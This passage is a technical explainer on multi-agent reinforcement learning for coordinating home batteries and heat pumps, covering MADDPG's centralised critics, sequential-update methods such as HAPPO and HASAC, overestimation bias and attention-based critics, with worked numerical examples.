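Part of the gap between Charbonnier's homes and the optimiser arises because the optimiser uses information that no real controller would have. A fairer benchmark would first limit the optimiser to the forecasts available at the time, and then to the observations of a single home, so that the designer could measure separately how much each restriction worsens performance.

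## MADDPG: training each controller with a critic that sees every action

An independent learner's critic averages over its neighbours' past actions, and that average goes out of date as the neighbours learn. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) removed the need for this average with multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), which gives each agent's critic the actions of all agents as inputs. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better, and few researchers still use MADDPG itself. However, many later methods kept its centralised critic.

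Lowe and colleagues designed MADDPG under conditions that suit a district of buildings. In operation, each agent may use only its own observations. Training cannot rely on a differentiable model of the environment, meaning formulas for how a small change in an action changes the outcome, or on a special channel for messages between agents. The method also had to handle agents whose interests conflict.

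### The deterministic policy gradient

The simplest way to improve a policy is to try random actions and make the ones that earned a high reward more likely. Lowe and colleagues showed that this can scale badly with the number of agents. Suppose $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and all earn a reward of 1 only if everyone chooses 1. The agents then learn something from a single trial only with probability $0.5^N$, which is one in four for two agents and one in 1,024 for ten. A demand response contract that pays only if every home delivers has the same structure.

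MADDPG builds on a single-agent method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), that takes its direction from a critic instead. Its actor $\mu_\theta$, a network with weights $\theta$, outputs one definite action for each state. The actor improves by following

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q^\mu(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\Big]$$

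where $J$ is the expected return and $\mathcal D$ is the replay buffer. The second factor is the slope of the critic: how much the estimated return would rise if the action were slightly larger. The first factor is how the action changes when the actor's weights change. Their product gives the change in the weights that raises the estimated return.

Suppose a district draws 10 kW this hour and will draw 12 kW in a later hour, and the cost is the squared load. If a battery charges at $a$ kW now and discharges the same amount later, then, ignoring losses and discounting, an accurate critic gives

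$$Q(a)=-(10+a)^2-(12-a)^2,\qquad \frac{dQ}{da}=4-4a$$

At $a=0$ the slope is 4, so the actor learns to charge more. The slope reaches zero at 1 kW, where the draw is 11 kW in both hours. The method suits batteries because the actor does not have to compare all possible charging rates.

*Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) writes the exact theorem as an average over the states that the current policy visits. DDPG averages over states from the replay buffer, an approximation that lets it reuse old data. Because the actor always gives the same action in the same state, DDPG also has to add random noise to the actions during training to learn what other actions do.

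### One critic per agent, over everyone's actions

MADDPG gives agent $i$ an actor $\mu_i(o_i)$ that sees only its own observation, and a critic $Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N)$. The input $x$ is information about the whole system, in the simplest case the observations of all agents together, $x=(o_1,\dots,o_N)$. The replay buffer holds joint records $(x,a_1,\dots,a_N,r_1,\dots,r_N,x')$. For each record, the target for agent $i$'s critic is

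$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,\bar Q_i(x',a_1',\dots,a_N')\Big|_{a_j'=\bar\mu_j(o_j')}$$

The bars mark slowly updated copies, as in SAC, but here the actors have copies too. These target actors supply the next action of every agent, not only of agent $i$. The critic then reduces its squared error,

$$\mathcal L_i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N)-y_i\big)^2\Big]$$

and the actor follows the critic's slope with respect to its own action only:

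$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J=\mathbb{E}_{x,a\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Big]$$

Agent $i$'s own action in this formula comes from its current actor, while the other agents' actions come from the buffer.

### One training step in a district

Take 25 homes, each with a battery, a heat pump and 30 observations.

1. Each home's controller computes two actions from its 30 observations, adds noise and carries them out.
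2. Each home sends the trainer its observations, its two actions and its reward, 33 numbers an hour. The trainer stores them as one joint record together with the next hour's observations.
3. The trainer draws a batch of old records. For home 1, it runs all 25 target actors on the next observations, passes their 50 actions to home 1's target critic and computes $y_1$.
4. It moves home 1's critic towards those targets. The critic has 800 inputs: 750 observations and 50 actions.
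5. It replaces home 1's stored actions with the ones its actor would choose now, leaves the other 24 homes' actions as stored, reads off the critic's slope and updates the actor.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for the other homes and moves every target copy slightly towards its original, by 1% in the original paper.

When training ends, each home keeps its own actor, which maps 30 numbers to two. With two hidden layers of 64 units, the size Lowe and colleagues used for most of their tests, the actor has about 6,300 weights. Each critic has about 55,000, and the trainer can delete all 25 critics and the replay buffer.

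In a simulator, the trainer already has all this information. In real homes, somebody has to collect it. Salazar-Peña and colleagues object that a centralised critic in an energy market needs every participant's private costs, battery states and preferences. The trainer also needs every home's current actor, or at least a good copy, to compute the targets.

### What the extra inputs make stationary

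The case for MADDPG rests on one equality. For any two sets of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)=P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N)=P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N,\pi_1',\dots,\pi_N')$$

Given the current state and every agent's action, the next state doesn't depend on the agents' policies. If all 25 batteries charge at a given rate, physics determines their states of charge an hour later, whether the controllers are in their first week of training or their last. A reward that depends only on the state and the joint action is also unaffected by the policies. An independent learner leaves out the other agents' actions, so the transitions it sees are averaged over their policies and shift as those policies change.

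Because of this equality, the trainer can reuse old records. The reward and next state in a record from last year are still correct for the joint action stored with them. Only the next actions $a'$ depend on the policies, and the trainer recomputes those with the target actors at each update.

But the argument needs $s$ to be the full state, and $x$ often contains less. Two homes may both have air at 20°C while the walls of one are warmer because its heat pump ran all afternoon. If nobody measures the walls, the next hour's temperature depends partly on what the controller did earlier, and so on its policy. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast-Timescale Demand Response of Residential Loads* (Mai, Nekoei and colleagues, 2023) simulates air-conditioned houses in which each agent observes the temperature of the building's mass as well as the air, but few real homes have a sensor for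 the mass. A partial remedy is to base the actors and critics on the history of observations, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) does in its version of MADDPG.

Even with the full state, the critic's value keeps changing, because it includes everything that happens after the current hour. Writing $\mu$ for the agents' current policies,

$$Q_i^{\mu}(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)=R_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[Q_i^{\mu}\big(s',\mu_1(o_1'),\dots,\mu_N(o_N')\big)\Big]$$

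The reward and the distribution of $s'$ are fixed, but the last term changes whenever any agent's policy does. Suppose a home charges its battery at noon to discharge 3 kW at 7 p.m., when the district load is 20 kW. Under a squared cost, that discharge saves $20^2-17^2=111$. If the neighbours then learn to discharge 10 kW in the same hour, it saves only $10^2-7^2=51$. Charging at noon has the same physical effect as before but is worth less than half as much. The critic also learns this with a delay, because each target uses an estimate from only one hour ahead, so the correction must propagate back from the evening to noon.

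A critic in a single-agent actor-critic method has the same problem with its own actor, but with 25 homes the critic has to follow 25 actors. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that non-stationarity affects every critic that estimates the value of the current policies, including centralised ones. In *3DPG*, a paper about a variant of MADDPG, Redder, Ramaswamy and Karl (2022) conclude that MADDPG smooths the non-stationarity without removing it.

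### The two homes, with a critic that sees both

In the two-home game with the shared reward, a centralised critic has four values to learn: $-36$ if both homes charge in hour A, $-36$ if both charge in hour B, and $-18$ for each of the two ways to split. These values do not depend on how often either home chooses either hour. A buffer in which the partner chose A 80% of the time still holds 200 examples of B in every 1,000, which is plenty. Old data can help, because they cover joint actions that the homes now rarely try. The critic would have to extrapolate only if the partner had never charged in B.

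The actor's update reintroduces the stale-data problem. With the original formula, home 1 compares the two hours by averaging the critic's four values over its partner's stored actions. If the partner now charges in A only 20% of the time, home 1 still values A at $-32.4$ and B at $-21.6$, although averaging over the partner's current behaviour would swap the two values. Home 1 therefore moves towards B, where its partner now charges most nights. An independent learner makes the same mistake with this buffer, but here the critic is correct.

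The error also appears with continuous actions, for which Lowe and colleagues designed the method. Let $a_i$ be the share of its 3 kilowatt-hours that home $i$ draws in hour A. The slope of the reward with respect to $a_1$ is $36\,(1-a_1-a_2)$. If home 1 splits its load evenly ($a_1 = 0.5$) and the partner's stored shares average 0.8, the slope is $-10.8$ and home 1 moves load to B. If the critic instead uses the partner's current share of 0.2, the slope is $+10.8$ and home 1 moves load to A.

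The trainer can fix this by feeding all the stored observations through the current actors, so that every $a_j$ in the actor's update is $\mu_j(o_j)$. It already has the other actors because it needs them for the critic's targets. Iqbal and Sha (2018) also drew all actions from the current policies in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) applied the correction to every version of MADDPG it tested.

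Stored actions also include exploration noise, a drawback that Redder and colleagues analysed. An agent that learns from them adapts to partners that sometimes act at random but will not do so in operation. If exploration eventually stops, the difference disappears in the long run. In their experiment, two agents moved around a plane to cover landmarks, and the stored-action and current-action versions did equally well. The researchers then changed the reward so that it shrank when the agents faced different directions. Over ten runs, the current-action version learned better policies faster, but its training was more variable.

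Sampling recent records more often is a weaker fix. In *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning*, Walden, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained predators to catch a prey agent with a frozen policy. Their buffer could hold all 30,000 training episodes, including 2,000 of purely random actions, and standard MADDPG sampled uniformly from all of it. Favouring recent records improved the reward. Giving each actor a prediction of what the other agents had just done also improved the reward, and made progress faster and steadier. They ran each version only once, so the ranking is weak evidence.

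Current actions do not stop the homes from overshooting when both move at once, so small steps are still necessary.

Current actions also don't help the agents reach a better plan that requires them to move together. Wei and colleagues gave two agents a reward surface with two hills, a broad one with a peak reward of 0 and a narrow one with a peak reward of 10. MADDPG never reached the narrow hill in 50 runs, while their own method, which starts with very random joint actions and then quickly reduces the randomness, reached it in 72% of them. They attribute MADDPG's failure to averaging over stored actions. But they also note that the slope leads to the lower hill from almost everywhere, so agents that used current actions would usually have climbed that hill too.

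### How much a centralised critic can change

Current actions give home 1 values of $-21.6$ for hour A and $-32.4$ for hour B, and a separate critic would learn the same values if it had enough fresh data about the partner's current behaviour. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove this more generally for fully cooperative problems. Once both kinds of critic have converged to the true values of the current policies, they give the actors the same update on average. A centralised critic therefore does not lead the homes to a better plan than an accurate separate critic would. It may become accurate sooner, though, since it does not have to relearn the four outcomes each time the partner changes.

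The proof assumes that the critics stay accurate as the policies change, which Lyu and colleagues call unrealistic. It also covers actors with stochastic policies that learn from current data, not MADDPG's deterministic ones. But it casts doubt on Lowe and colleagues' explanation for MADDPG's success, that letting the critic see every agent's action removes a source of noise.

In the two-home game, the centralised critic learns from less noisy targets but makes the actor's updates noisier. Suppose both homes choose their actions by coin flip. The centralised critic's targets contain no noise, because both homes charging in A always gives $-36$. A separate critic's target for home 1 charging in A is $-36$ on some nights and $-18$ on others, so it needs more data. Once the separate critic has learned the average, however, it always gives home 1's actor a value of $-27$ for that action, while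 the centralised critic gives $-36$ or $-18$ depending on the partner's action in that sample. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for converged critics, the actor's updates are noisier with a centralised critic in general.

### Separate rewards and the incentive problem

MADDPG gives each agent its own critic because each may have its own reward. COMA, which Foerster and others published in the same year, uses one critic for a team with a shared reward. Separate critics allow the agents to cooperate, compete or do some of both, as when homes each pay their own bill but share a penalty for the district peak.

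If all rewards are identical, the $N$ separate critics learn the same function. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* therefore uses a single shared critic in the cooperative case. A district of 25 homes with one common tracking penalty needs one critic instead of 25.

This flexibility means that MADDPG trains controllers to maximise whatever rewards the designer sets, including bad ones. In the two-home game with fixed prices, home 1's critic correctly learns that the cheap hour is better for home 1 and that home 2's action makes no difference, so MADDPG does not prevent the rebound peak. A price that rises with the load makes the other home's action matter, but each critic still estimates only its own home's bill, so the designer has to put the district's cost into the reward.

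### Estimated neighbours and policy ensembles

Lowe and colleagues added two extensions. One removes the need to know the other agents' policies when computing the target $y_i$. Agent $i$ keeps its own model $\hat\mu_i^j$ of each other agent $j$ and trains it to predict that agent's actions from its observations by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{o_j,a_j}\Big[\log\hat\mu_i^j(a_j\mid o_j)+\lambda\,\mathcal H(\hat\mu_i^j)\Big]$$

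The entropy term, with a small weight $\lambda=0.001$, keeps the model from becoming overconfident. The target then uses the modelled actions instead of the true ones. In a task where one agent had to direct another with messages, agents that used models succeeded as often as agents that knew the true policies and took little longer to learn, even though one of the models still matched the true policy rather poorly.

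This could help in a district if the homes' controllers came from different manufacturers that shared operating data but not their software. It does not protect the households' data, because the models learn from the neighbours' observations and actions. The number of models also grows quickly with the number of homes. If 25 homes each model the other 24, they need 600 models.

The other extension aims to keep agents from adapting too closely to the partners or opponents they trained with. Each agent has $K$ actors, each with its own replay buffer, and uses one chosen at random for each training episode. Lowe and colleagues tested ensembles of two or three actors in competitive games. Against single-policy opponents, adversaries with ensembles occupied the target 5% longer in one game and 31% longer in another, and prey with ensembles had 38% fewer collisions. The cooperating side gained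 little, and in the predator-prey game its catches rose from 0.201 to 0.211 per episode.

These games do not test whether ensembles help a home cooperate with a replacement controller, but *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) comes closer. Three agents had to cover three landmarks. MADDPG agents did very well with their training partners but failed with partners whose policies were new to them. Ensembles improved the results with familiar partners but did not close the gap. A district that expects to replace controllers one at a time would need to train specifically for that.

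### The original experiments

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in a simple two-dimensional world in which agents move among landmarks and sometimes send messages. In the communication task, a speaker that could not move had to tell a listener which of three coloured landmarks to go to. The table shows how often the listener reached the correct landmark after 25,000 training episodes.

| Method | Critic | Reached the target |
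|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Centralised | 84.0% |
| DDPG | Separate | 32.0% |
| DQN (deep Q-learning) | Separate | 24.8% |
| TRPO (a policy gradient method with limited steps) | Separate | 20.6% |
| Actor-critic | Separate | 17.2% |
| REINFORCE (a basic policy gradient method) | None | 13.6% |

With the older methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and stop in the middle of the landmarks. The authors suspect that the learning signal was inconsistent, because a speaker that sends the correct message still loses reward whenever the listener moves the wrong way. A centralised critic takes both actions as input, so it can attribute the loss to the listener.

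The cooperative navigation task is more like a district. The agents share a reward for covering all the landmarks and are penalised for colliding, so they do best by spreading out, as homes do by charging at different hours. With three agents, MADDPG had 44% fewer collisions than independent DDPG, and its agents finished about 5% closer to the landmarks. With six, it had 14% fewer collisions and the distances were practically equal. These results come from only three training runs per method, compared with ten for the communication task.

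MADDPG also did better in most of the competitive games. When the prey was 30% faster than the predators, MADDPG predators caught DDPG prey 16.1 times an episode, while DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey 10.3 times. But when the prey was twice as fast as the predators and trained with MADDPG, DDPG predators caught it more often than MADDPG predators did, 0.298 times an episode compared with 0.202.

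The gap is therefore very large when one agent has information that another needs, but modest when every agent can see what it needs. Lowe and colleagues did not compare MADDPG with independent SAC, which did not yet exist. In later robot-navigation tests by Pshenitsyn and colleagues, independent DDPG beat MADDPG by a wide margin.

### Batteries and heat pumps

MADDPG can control a battery almost without changes, because the actor can output the charging rate directly and a small change in the rate makes a small change in the outcome. However, the original paper's discount factor of 0.95 may be too low for a battery that has to save its charge for the following evening, since a reward seven hours away keeps 70% of its weight and one a day away keeps 29%.

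The original paper also updated the networks once per 100 new samples. At one sample an hour, that is about one update every four days, or 87 a year, so a building simulation needs either many simulated years or more frequent updates.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Smart Community Energy Management* (2024) adapts the method to buildings that each have a heating and cooling system and an electric car charger. Every hour, each agent sets the thermostat within its permitted range and chooses the car's charging power. It observes the date and hour, the outdoor and indoor temperatures, the price, its own recent consumption, whether the car is present and how charged it is, and the community's total demand. The actor therefore still needs a live reading of total demand after training.

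Each building's reward combines comfort, charging, electricity cost and the building's share of the community's peak. Because these rewards differ, each agent has its own critic. The paper compares the standard centralised critic with a version that shares less information.

Exploration noise has to match the equipment. For the thermostat, the paper uses noise that changes gradually from hour to hour, so the setting does not jump around. For the charger, it uses noise that favours the extremes, because the useful choices are often full power or none. The charger also has a minimum power, and the simulator sets any lower request to zero. Small changes in the action below that minimum have no effect, so an accurate critic has zero slope there and gives the actor no signal to start charging. Noise that often requests full power gives the critic examples from outside this flat range.

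MADDPG suits equipment that can only switch on or off less well, because it relies on the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to each action. Mai and colleagues control air conditioners that are either on or off and must stay off for 40 seconds after stopping, so they use multi-agent versions of proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning. Their reward would suit MADDPG, since it combines a penalty for each home's own temperature error with a shared penalty for missing the power target. Lowe and colleagues used MADDPG with discrete messages by replacing the hard choice with Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth random approximation that has usable slopes. Iqbal and Sha did the same for movements.

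### SAC with a centralised critic

The same critic design works with SAC. Each agent $i$ has a random policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)$ and a critic $Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N)$, whose target is

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a_j'\sim\pi_j(\cdot\mid o_j')}\Big[\bar Q_i(x',a_1',\dots,a_N')-\alpha\log\pi_i(a_i'\mid o_i')\Big]$$

The actor maximises the average of $Q_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_N)-\alpha\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)$, with every agent's action drawn from its current policy. Versions that keep SAC's two critics use the lower of the two estimates. After training, each home again keeps only its actor.

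| | MADDPG (original) | SAC with a centralised critic |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | One action for each observation | A range of actions with probabilities |
| Exploration | Noise added to the action | The policy's own randomness, weighted by $\alpha$ |
| Critic's target | Reward and future value | The same plus an entropy bonus |
| Neighbours' actions in the actor's update | From the replay buffer | From their current policies |

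Only the first three rows are essential differences, since MADDPG can also draw the neighbours' actions from their current policies.

The entropy bonus affects the two homes as it did without a centralised critic. Each home's probabilities depend on the joint values averaged over its partner's current behaviour, and an accurate separate critic gives the same average. At a temperature above 9, both homes therefore still choose either hour with equal probability and pay 27. MADDPG's actors are deterministic, so they don't have to keep randomising. If the two actors differ, one can settle in hour A and the other in hour B at a cost of 18. But MADDPG stops exploring as soon as the designer removes the noise, and it can get stuck with whatever plan it has reached.

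Iqbal and Sha built a SAC version of MADDPG as a baseline for their own method and ran each algorithm six times. In one task, four rovers could not see their surroundings, and each depended on messages from one of four towers. Both versions of MADDPG did well, and independent DDPG failed. In another task, eight agents that could all see one another collected treasure, largely for a shared reward. Both versions of MADDPG did poorly, and independent DDPG did surprisingly well. The choice between SAC and DDPG mattered less than whether an agent's reward depended on something that only another agent could see. Iqbal and Sha suspect that the large observations in the treasure task overloaded a critic that processes all of its input at once.

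A district has features of both tasks. All the homes' controllers observe the same price and weather, and often the same target, which makes separate critics more adequate. But no controller observes how full the neighbours' batteries are, which determines how much the neighbours can reduce the evening peak.

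## What a centralised critic leaves unsolved, and later methods

Even with a perfect centralised critic, the homes update their policies separately, and usually all at the same time. A critic for a large district is also hard to train, tends to overestimate the value of some actions, and relies on information that the actors will not have during operation.

### When every home moves at once

Suppose $N$ homes each divide 3 kilowatt-hours between hour A and hour B, and all receive minus the squared-load cost as their reward. Let $a_i$ be the share that home $i$ draws in hour A, and let $G=\sum_i(a_i-\tfrac12)$ measure how far the district is from an even split. A perfect critic gives every home the same slope, $-36G$. If each home takes a step of size $\eta$ along that slope, the gap becomes

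$$G_{\text{new}}=(1-36\,\eta N)\,G$$

The homes overshoot if $\eta$ is above $1/(36N)$, and the gap grows with every update if $\eta$ is above $1/(18N)$. With $\eta = 1/72$, two homes close the gap in one update, while ten homes turn it into a gap four times as large in the other direction. Every slope is correct, but each home responds to the whole gap as if no other home were responding. The stability limit on $\eta$ for 100 homes is one fiftieth of the limit for two.

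Updating homes one after another avoids this, provided the trainer recomputes the slope before each update with the shares that earlier homes have just adopted. Each update then multiplies the gap by $1-36\eta$, and a full round multiplies it by $(1-36\eta)^N$. Any step below $1/18$ is stable, regardless of the number of homes. The homes that update first shift the most load. With a step of $1/72$, the first closes half of the gap and the second closes a quarter. A random order spreads the load shifting more evenly.

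### HAPPO and HASAC: one agent at a time

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) discourages large policy changes. It compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that collected the data, and the actor's objective stops rising once the ratio of the two leaves a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. But this limit applies to each home separately. If 100 homes each raise their probability of charging in hour A from 50% to 60%, every ratio is 1.2, still within the range, but the expected load in that hour rises from 150 to 180 kW.

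*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains the general problem: even agents that share one reward can have conflicting update directions, so separate improvements may not add up to a better joint policy. Its remedy starts from the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. For any order of the agents, the advantage of a joint action splits into one term per agent:

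$$A(s,a)=\sum_{m=1}^{N}A_m\big(s,a_m\mid a_1,\dots,a_{m-1}\big)$$

Each term measures what agent $m$'s action adds, given what the agents before it have chosen. Suppose each home chooses its hour by coin flip, which gives an expected reward of $-27$, and they happen to choose different hours, which gives a reward of $-18$. The joint advantage is 9. Home 1's choice of hour A contributes nothing, because both hours have an expected reward of $-27$ when home 2 chooses by coin flip. Home 2's choice of hour B contributes all 9, given that home 1 has chosen A.

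The paper's algorithm, heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation (HAPPO), follows the same order in training, updating the agents one at a time. Each agent multiplies its advantages by the ratio of new to old probabilities for the actions of the agents that have already updated. This lets it account for their new policies using data collected under the old ones. If no agent's own term falls, the joint return cannot fall. Exact calculations satisfy this condition, but networks trained on samples only approximate it. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that HAPPO is one of a wider family of algorithms that update the agents in a random order and have the same guarantee. The agents do not have to share a network, which suits a district where one home has a battery and another has only a heat pump.

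The soft actor-critic version is HASAC, by Liu and colleagues, which converges to a quantal response equilibrium. The agents update one at a time, each moving to the probabilities that best balance reward and entropy, given the new policies of the agents before it and the old policies of those after it. When two homes each started with a 60% probability of choosing hour A and updated simultaneously at a temperature of 4.5, their probabilities swung between 98% and 2%. If they take turns instead, their probabilities are 7% and 97% after two rounds, with an expected cost of 19.8. They then approach the resting point, where the expected cost is 18.7.

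The guarantee rules out updates that lower the return, but it does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which two agents earn 5, 10 or 20 for agreeing on one of three actions. Both start with a 60% probability of choosing the action worth 5. MAPPO and HAPPO both settle on that action, because an agent that switches alone lowers the reward. HASAC reaches 20 because its entropy bonus keeps the agents trying the other actions. An entropy bonus will not always be enough. In the evening contract, full shedding is still home 1's worst option against a random partner, so home 1 leans towards partial shedding, and home 2, updating next, then has even less reason to shed fully.

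Taking turns is also slow, because 100 homes need 100 updates that the trainer cannot run in parallel. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) add in *SrSv* that finding the best order can be computationally intractable in large systems. Their method instead uses a transformer network to choose the agents' actions in sequence, each based on the actions already chosen. They tested it with up to 1,024 simulated cars and report that it beat existing methods at that scale. In a district, such a controller would need live observations from every home, so it gives up decentralised execution.

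### Anticipating the other homes' updates

Agents can also update simultaneously and try to allow for one another's changes. In *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues, 2025), each agent first computes its ordinary update. It then returns to its old weights and computes the update again against the other agents' updated policies, and it can repeat this $K$ times. The final policy is still only one step from the old one, but that step takes the others' steps into account. This is simple with a MADDPG critic, since the trainer replaces the other agents' actions with those their updated actors would choose.

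Reddi and colleagues prove that the repetitions converge if the learning rate is below $1/(L(N-1))$, where $L$ measures how strongly one agent's slope depends on the other agents' weights. This limit also shrinks as the district grows. In the charging game, two levels of anticipation multiply the gap by $1-36\eta N+(36\eta)^2N(N-1)$. The table shows how much of the gap remains after one round with ten homes. A negative figure means the excess load has moved to the other hour.

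| Step size | All at once | One after another | Anticipating ($K=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/720 | 50% | 60% | 73% |
| 1/360 | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 1/200 | −80% | 14% | 212% |
| 1/72 | −400% | 0.1% | 1,850% |

Anticipation does worse than either alternative here. At a step of $1/360$, each home predicts that the other nine will remove nine tenths of the gap, so it does only a tenth of its share. At larger steps, each home predicts that the others will overshoot and moves the wrong way to compensate.

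The published results are much better, but they come from different kinds of task. In the paper's illustration, two agents have to meet, so each benefits from aiming for where the other is going. MAPPO with two levels matched or beat every other method on nine of 11 maps in a fast version of the StarCraft benchmark, and it was the only method to win every battle on two of them. Higher levels added little, while computing time grew roughly in proportion to $K$. None of the tests involved sharing out a load, so the table is a reason to try the method on a small district first.

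### Why both kinds of critic give the same average update

Smaller or better-ordered steps help the homes to reach an equilibrium, but the centralised critic does not steer them towards a better one. The reason is the theorem by Lyu and colleagues that both kinds of critic give the actors the same average update, which holds under these conditions:

- All the agents share one reward.
- Both critics have converged to the exact values of the current policies.
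- The training data come from those policies and not from an old replay buffer.
- The actors choose actions at random from a distribution and have the same form in both cases.
- The critics take observation histories as input, not the hidden state of the system.

The proof rests on one relation. If $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed so far, the value that a separate critic learns is the average of the centralised critic's values:

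$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(h,a)\mid h_i,a_i\big]$$

An independent learner's critic averages over the neighbours' actions as it learns. A centralised critic takes those actions as inputs, but the actor cannot observe the neighbours, so its update still averages over them.

The same relation explains why a centralised critic makes the actor's updates noisier. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* divides this extra variance into a part due to the neighbours' random actions and a part due to their observations, which the actor does not see. If each home in the charging game flips a coin to choose the hour in which it takes all 3 kilowatt-hours, the value of home 1's choice has a standard deviation of 9 with two homes and about 60 with ten.

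A centralised critic does not solve relative overgeneralisation. In the contract game, it quickly learns that full shedding by both homes is worth 10. But while home 2 acts at random, home 1's actor receives that value in only a third of the samples and $-10$ in the rest, so the update still pushes it away from full shedding. Lyu and colleagues ran the climbing game 50 times with each type of critic, and the agents ended at the safe plan with both. A fully central controller, which chooses both agents' actions together, always found the best plan.

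Their larger experiments, with 20 runs per method, showed little difference between the two critics on most tasks. Where they differed, the separate critics often did better. In one of these tasks, which resembles the charging problem, two cleaning robots in a maze earn rewards for visiting new places. They do best by taking different paths, but with a centralised critic both took the longer path. In another task, the agents had to catch a target together, and the centralised critic fell further behind when the grid grew from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12.

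The theorem does not show which complete algorithm will perform better, because in practice critics lag behind the policies, and a centralised critic may lag less. *On Centralized Critics* therefore describes the choice as a trade-off between a decentralised critic, which is less accurate, and a centralised critic, which makes actor updates noisier.

In *FACMAC*, Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020) argue that the problem lies in how MADDPG uses its critic. Their method draws every agent's action from its current policy and updates all the actors together along the gradient of the joint value. In a test game with a narrow ridge of rising reward, standard MADDPG stayed at the start, while MADDPG with this joint update reached the top.

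For a smooth critic and separate actor networks, the joint gradient is each agent's own gradient placed side by side. The gain therefore probably came from using current actions instead of stored ones, the same correction that stops the two homes from reacting to each other's outdated behaviour. This correction helps agents follow a reward ridge they are already on, but it does not help two homes that have settled on partial shedding, because the reward falls in every direction before it rises.

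### Overrated actions and twin critics

An actor is trained to choose actions that its critic rates highly, so it tends to choose actions that the critic overestimates. Suppose two charging schedules are both worth $-27$, and the critic's estimate of each is independently off by $+3$ or $-3$ with equal probability. The higher estimate will be 1.5 too high on average. With ten equally good schedules, the highest estimate will be almost 3 too high on average. A centralised critic for 25 homes with two devices each has 50 action inputs, and 25 actors adjust them at once, so there are many opportunities for such errors.

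The error also compounds, because the critic's targets contain its own estimates. If every target is too high by $b$, the excess builds up to $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and $b=1.5$, the values end up about 150 too high. A uniform excess would not change the ranking of actions, but in practice the excess differs between actions, so a controller may keep its battery full for an evening gain that does not exist.

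Johannes Ackermann and colleagues found this bias in MADDPG in 2019 and proposed MATD3, which adapts TD3, a single-agent successor of DDPG. Each agent has two centralised critics, and the target uses the lower of their two estimates. In the example, the lower of two estimates for a given schedule is 1.5 too low on average. Underestimating is safer, because an actor avoids actions whose values the critic estimates too low, and such errors spread less. MATD3 also adds a little noise to the actions in the target, which smooths out narrow spikes in the critic, and it updates the actors less often than the critics. It did better than MADDPG on six cooperative and competitive tasks.

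SAC has used twin critics from the start, while plain MADDPG has one critic per agent. An experiment comparing plain MADDPG with independent SAC therefore varies the number of critics as well as whether training is centralised, so SAC may do better for reasons unrelated to independent training.

### Critics for many buildings

For 25 homes, each with 30 observations and two actions, the MADDPG critics have about 1.4 million weights in total. For 100 homes, each critic has 3,200 inputs and the total is about 21 million weights, which is 15 times as many for four times the homes. Most of the 3,200 inputs matter little to any one home.

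Attention critics keep the input to each critic's final layers at a fixed size. The network first turns each home's observation and action into a short vector. From these it computes a query $q_i$ for the home in question, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every other home. The critic for home $i$ then receives its own vector and one summary of the rest:

$$x_i=\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l\neq i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l)}$$

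Training adjusts the weights $w_{ij}$ so that home $i$'s critic gives the most weight to the homes that affect its return. Iqbal and Sha introduced this design in the paper with the rover and treasure-collection experiments. Xie, Ajagekar and You (2023), in *Multi-Agent attention-based deep reinforcement learning for demand response in grid-responsive buildings*, applied it in CityLearn, where each agent controlled a building's battery and its heat and cold storage. They argue that joining all the observations into one long input works only when there are few buildings, and they report a net load over 6% lower than with standard methods such as DDPG and SAC.

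Attention can also handle homes that join or leave. An ordinary critic has a fixed number of inputs, so the designer has to size it for the largest possible district and fill the empty places with dummy values. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of this padding by training networks to compute the mean of up to ten numbers, with dummy values in the unused places. An ordinary network learned more slowly as the number of dummy values grew, while an attention network did much better throughout.

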